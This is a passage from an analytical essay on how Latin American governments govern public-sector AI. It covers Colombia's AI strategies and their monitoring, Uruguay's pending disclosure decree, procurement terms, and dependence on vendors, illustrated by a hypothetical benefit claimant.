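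According to the OECD's *Digital Government Outlook 2026*, 14 of 36 OECD countries require a risk assessment before government AI is deployed, 11 have a formal transparency standard, and 6 have an open algorithm register. Eight have a channel for citizens' feedback or complaints about AI in government. The OECD classes these channels as engagement, but for someone like Ana they may be the most direct form of accountability.

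These figures, like the audit figures from the same survey, cover January 2023 to December 2024 and exclude Germany and the United States. They predate Canada's 2025 amendment and most of the growth in the British register.

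## Colombia's AI strategy and safeguards in Latin America

An impact assessment or a public register works only if some official has the job, the money and a deadline for producing it. Santiso addresses this problem in the first part of his OECD essay, on strategy, using Colombia as his model. More than 60 countries had a national AI strategy when he wrote, but he complains that some are more like "a list of principles or a checklist of projects". He calls Colombia's a great example of an actionable strategy, driven from the centre of government. He credits it with objectives with specific actions, measurable goals, responsible actors, time frames, funding mechanisms and monitoring instruments.

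A hypothetical example shows what each feature adds. Suppose a government declares that it will make benefit systems more transparent. That objective becomes an action when the government commits to publishing an account of every model that scores benefit claims. A measurable goal specifies the number of models, such as all 40 in use. Making the social affairs ministry responsible keeps departments from waiting for one another to act. A deadline lets parliament see when the ministry is late, and funding for two analysts makes it harder for the ministry to blame delays on a lack of staff. For monitoring, another office counts the published accounts every six months and reports any shortfall.

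Santiso draws on a comparison of six national strategies, including a Peruvian draft, in OECD/CAF's *The Strategic and Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Public Sector* (2022).

| Feature | Colombia | Argentina, Brazil, Chile, Peru and Uruguay |
|---|---|---|
| Objectives and specific actions | Yes | All five |
| Measurable goals | Yes | Argentina and Chile; Uruguay in part |
| Responsible actors | For each action | Chile for each action; Argentina for each broad theme |
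| Time frames | Clear periods | Argentina for some actions; Chile gives start dates only |
| Funding mechanisms | Yes | None |
| Monitoring instrument | Yes | None |

Anyone can check this comparison, because a strategy either contains a budget or doesn't. But it covers only documents, and OECD/CAF cautioned that these features do not guarantee successful implementation. Santiso also had ties to both the report and Colombia. He had helped to shape the report, and CAF, his employer at the time, worked with Colombia on a panel of AI experts and on an alliance of governments that promotes govtech.

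Mexico's experience shows why Santiso cares whether governments carry out their AI strategies. Its government launched the region's first AI strategy in March 2018, and a new administration took office that December. Officials who had worked on the strategy told the OECD and CAF that a shift in priorities had since halted much of the country's digital government work. A budget and a monitoring office might have slowed this, although a new president can cut both.

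### What Colombia carried out

Colombia's *Política Nacional para la Transformación Digital e Inteligencia Artificial* (2019) deals with digital technology in both business and government, although Santiso describes it as a strategy for AI in the public sector. Preparing for AI is one of its four aims, along with removing barriers to digital technology, supporting innovation and training people. CONPES, the council that approves the country's economic and social policies, passed it in November 2019 for five years, at a cost of about 121,619 million pesos (roughly 36 million US dollars at the time).

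The government kept at least some of its commitments. In October 2021 it launched the final version of an Ethical Framework for AI, which combines ten principles, including explanation and human control, with tools such as algorithm audits and privacy assessments. It also built the monitoring that Santiso calls rare. The OECD's *Efforts to develop a responsible, trustworthy and human-centric approach*, a chapter of the joint report, describes SisCONPES, a tool that tracks every line of action in the strategy and reports progress and difficulties to the bodies in charge, notably the presidency. Colombia also set up a public dashboard on how state bodies apply the ethical principles.

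SisCONPES therefore reports mainly to the people whose work it tracks. The presidency can use it to see when a ministry is behind schedule, but a completed action does not show that a benefit model treats claimants fairly.

In the successor policy, *Política Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial* (2025), CONPES saw progress since 2019 in creating the conditions for digital technology, but judged that Colombia still had little capacity to research, develop and adopt AI or to use it ethically. The problems it identified include weak means of verifying ethical principles, a shortage of good representative data, and low use of AI in public bodies. The record shows that Colombia produced some of what it promised in 2019, but not that it carried out the plan. The policy's summary does not say how many of the 2019 actions the government completed.

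The new policy has 106 actions running to 2030 and will cost about 479,273 million pesos, all of it for AI. That is nearly four times the earlier sum, without adjusting for inflation. Like the first policy, it has sections on monitoring and funding, and one line of action is to develop ways to check whether public and private systems follow ethical principles. A right-wing government approved the first policy and a left-wing government approved the second, so work on AI continued through the kind of political change that stalled it in Mexico. This lends some support to Santiso's case for concrete strategies. But more than five years after adopting a strategy with all six features, Colombia was still planning how to verify that its principles had any effect.

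### Where the essay finds its examples

Santiso's examples of algorithmic accountability come from the United States, Spain, the United Kingdom, Canada and the Netherlands, and none come from Latin America. The essay cites Latin American countries on other topics: Colombia for strategy and govtech, Argentina for training, Chile for procurement and a data partnership, and Brazil for funding start-ups.

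The joint report describes several safeguards from the region that he could have cited. Uruguay's digital agency, Agesic, had published a questionnaire to help project teams examine an algorithm's likely effects. Mexico had adapted Canada's impact assessment into a guide with four levels. At the highest level, a federal body had to register the system, test it every quarter, publish information about its training data, and report on its effectiveness every six months. In principle, those reports would show the system's results, which the Canadian score mostly does not measure.

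There are fair reasons for leaving these examples out. Santiso was writing about a conference in Brussels, the Mexican guide came from the administration whose work had stalled, and Agesic's questionnaire relied on project teams to assess themselves. The OECD also found that evidence of implementation was mostly unavailable, even in countries that had written accountability into their strategies or principles. Still, his selection can give readers the impression that Latin American governments should learn to build and buy AI first and import safeguards later.

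### Skills, contracts and the power to inspect

The Latin American examples bear on accountability because skills and contracts help determine who can inspect a system. Santiso cites Argentina's Artificial Intelligence Multidisciplinary Training Programme, which has tracks for programmers, data leads and AI project managers. If Ana's city employed such people, a data lead could ask how inspectors had chosen which past claims to check. A programmer could compare the model's errors in the two districts, and a project manager could delay the launch until both had finished. Without them, the city would have to rely on its supplier's assessment of the model's quality.

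These tracks, however, prepare people to build and run systems. Auditors and ombudsperson's investigators need some of the same knowledge. If a government trains only its delivery teams, the people who oversee them have to rely on explanations from the agencies they are checking. Santiso wants public servants generally to understand AI, but he does not connect training with the accountability bodies he lists elsewhere in the essay.

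Santiso's example from Chile is the Public Procurement Innovation Directive, which he says helps officials buy in more innovative ways and meet demand for new technologies. In innovative procurement, an agency often describes a problem and lets firms propose the method. The agency knows less in advance about what it will receive, so the contract needs more detailed terms on inspection.

Suppose two suppliers offer Ana's city the same fraud model. Under the first contract, the city receives only a score for each claim. The second adds the main factors behind each score, test results for each district, notice before any change to the model, and a right for outside auditors to examine it. The second may cost more, and it may deter small firms worried about their trade secrets. But it would let an official explain Ana's score of 74, which staff couldn't do under the first contract even after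 years of training.

Venezuela's law on digital government requires software licences to give the public administration access to the source code and freedom to modify it. Yet OECD/CAF placed Venezuela among the countries that needed significant effort to make progress on AI in the public sector. A right to the code is of little use to an administration without people who can read it, and even skilled readers would also need the training data.

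### Trust, data and explanations in the region

The OECD chapter's main reason for a cautious approach to AI is low and often declining trust in government. Principles alone had given officials little practical help. Seven of the 11 national digital agencies that answered a survey described insufficient guidance on the ethical use of data as a strong or moderate barrier. Some of the seven were from countries that had already adopted the OECD's AI principles or written their own.

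The chapter contrasts the explainability of two systems. Colombia's Constitutional Court made explainability a top priority for PretorIA, a system that helps select legal claims, because the system could influence judicial outcomes. In Salta, Argentina, an algorithm for predicting teenage pregnancy and school dropout was more opaque, and people were unsure how it reached its conclusions. The OECD says this contributed to scrutiny from civil society and a lack of trust in later years.

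The comparison suggests that explanations help, but the cases differ in other ways. Many people would object to a government predicting which teenagers will become pregnant, no matter how clearly it explained the model. A court that sorts petitions also already has a practice of giving reasons.

Santiso asks for data that is "inclusive and representative of the society", because a model trained on an unusual part of the population may produce biased or incomplete results for everyone else. This is sound advice, but it would not have helped Ana, because her city's files already covered every claimant and the skew came from uneven inspections. The city also needed evenly collected evidence of errors, which it could have gotten by checking a random sample of claims in each district.

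Uruguay's questionnaire covers human oversight by requiring teams to consider whether the system replaces a human decision, whether its effects are reversible, whether people can appeal, and whether staff can override it. It does not specify what the official's role should be. Data protection laws in Barbados, Brazil, Jamaica, Panama and Peru go further by giving people a right not to be subject to automated decisions, but the OECD found that the region's newer data protection laws generally omit ways to contest or appeal such decisions. It also found little public information about which systems governments had deployed and how they worked. Most countries had no means of monitoring systems in use, with Colombia the main exception.

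### The warnings in the 2020 interview

Santiso had described several of these obstacles two years before the essay, in an interview with Hunt in *Doing good with data* (2020). He was talking about digital reform during the pandemic, not algorithmic accountability, but he was more cautious than in the essay about what governments can achieve.

He said that staff often enter government data into Excel by hand and make many mistakes, so cleaning it is tedious but essential. He said lack of trust in government was a major challenge, caused partly by poor delivery and fake news, and thought more openness was probably part of the solution. He also warned that some policies are too ambitious for the administration to carry out. He told Hunt that many African and Latin American states collect taxes worth less than 20 per cent of GDP, and that many countries rely on short-term contracts instead of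 investing in permanent officials. He added that there was a gap between central and local government capabilities, which matters for a claim like Ana's because a city hall handles it.

The warning about capacity means that the six features may not be enough. A strategy can assign an action to a ministry, fund it and set a deadline, but the ministry may still have nobody who can test a model. Colombia's 2025 diagnosis is more consistent with this warning than with the essay's praise. In 2020, Santiso advised being ambitious, "but not too much so", and expecting institutional reform to take a long time. For algorithms, that could mean starting with the few systems that can stop a payment or send police to someone's door, and leaving the rest until a government has enough trained staff.

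### Newer rules in Chile, Uruguay and Argentina

GobLab, a research group at Universidad Adolfo Ibáñez, compiles a public repository of the Chilean government's algorithms. Chile's transparency council has also issued guidance on what agencies should publish about their algorithms. A university can maintain the repository when ministers lose interest, but it cannot force agencies to disclose their systems, and guidance is easier to ignore than a legal duty.

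Uruguay had the region's only strategy devoted entirely to AI in the public sector, and one of the strategy's eight objectives was to promote algorithmic transparency. The government's recommendations based on that strategy treat transparency and explainability together. An earlier presidential decree allows controlled test environments for innovative projects that need exceptions from regulation, and these environments must respect accountability, transparency and auditing.

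In November 2026, Uruguay's government was preparing a broader decree on AI in public administration. State bodies would have to disclose when they use AI, according to Caras y Caretas' *El Estado deberá decir cuándo usa inteligencia artificial*. On 24 November, Magni's *Orsi firmará decreto para regular uso de la inteligencia artificial* (2026) reported that President Yamandú Orsi would sign the decree and that Agesic would open channels for questions and complaints. A day later, la diaria's *Agesic prepara reglas para el uso de inteligencia artificial en el Estado* (2026) still described the rules as a proposal that Agesic planned to send to the executive. The decree was apparently unsigned in early December.

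If Orsi signs the draft, a person in Ana's position would learn that the state had used AI and would have somewhere to complain. The final text would determine whether she also received reasons or a new decision. Uruguay's strategy had no dedicated funding or monitoring and generally lacked time frames, and the country took about six years to draft a duty of disclosure. That fits Santiso's argument for actionable strategies, although Colombia had all six features and still struggled to verify its principles. Two countries are too few to show how much the features matter.

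Argentina's lower house has received a bill that would cover procurement more extensively. The Cámara de Diputados de la Nación's *Ley Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial, Transparencia Algorítmica y Protección de Datos Personales* (2026) would set principles and controls, including human supervision, for how the national government designs, buys and uses AI. Covering purchases could help officials insist on inspection rights before they sign a contract, but the bill is not law.

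### Weak legal safeguards and dependence on vendors

Paola Ricaurte, a researcher at Mexico's Tecnológico de Monterrey, and the freedom of expression organisation ARTICLE 19 criticise the region's weak legal safeguards and its governments' dependence on technology vendors. Santiso's proposals address the dependence on vendors more fully than the weak safeguards.

Santiso told Hunt that established suppliers, especially big technology companies, make it hard for start-ups to win government contracts. In the essay, he wants governments to diversify their suppliers and build their own expertise. Both would make it easier for a city to reject a bad contract or replace a poor model. But a start-up can guard its code as closely as a large company, and if it fails, the city may be left with a system that nobody can maintain. Santiso also had an institutional interest in diversifying suppliers, because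 his team at CAF had published an index of govtech in the region and launched an emergency investment fund. He said such start-ups were prime candidates for the fund.

Uruguay illustrates the trade-off in working with large vendors. Barrios (2026) reported in *Gobierno uruguayo desarrolla ocho proyectos de inteligencia artificial para mejorar procesos* that a laboratory backed by the government and Microsoft has completed three AI projects for the state and has five more under way. The projects include pest detection, document processing and administrative procedures. The partnership gives a small country expertise it might struggle to hire, and detecting pests poses little threat to anyone's rights. But the risk of dependence grows if the state later needs the same company to maintain, explain or replace a system that affects people's benefits.

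Santiso writes much less about legal safeguards. Standards that agencies can act on and the cooperation he proposes could expose a faulty model before it harms many people, but they don't give an individual the right to an explanation or the power to make an agency reconsider. He includes ombudspersons among the bodies that should cooperate, so Ana might be able to take her complaint to one, but he does not say what the city would then have to do about it.
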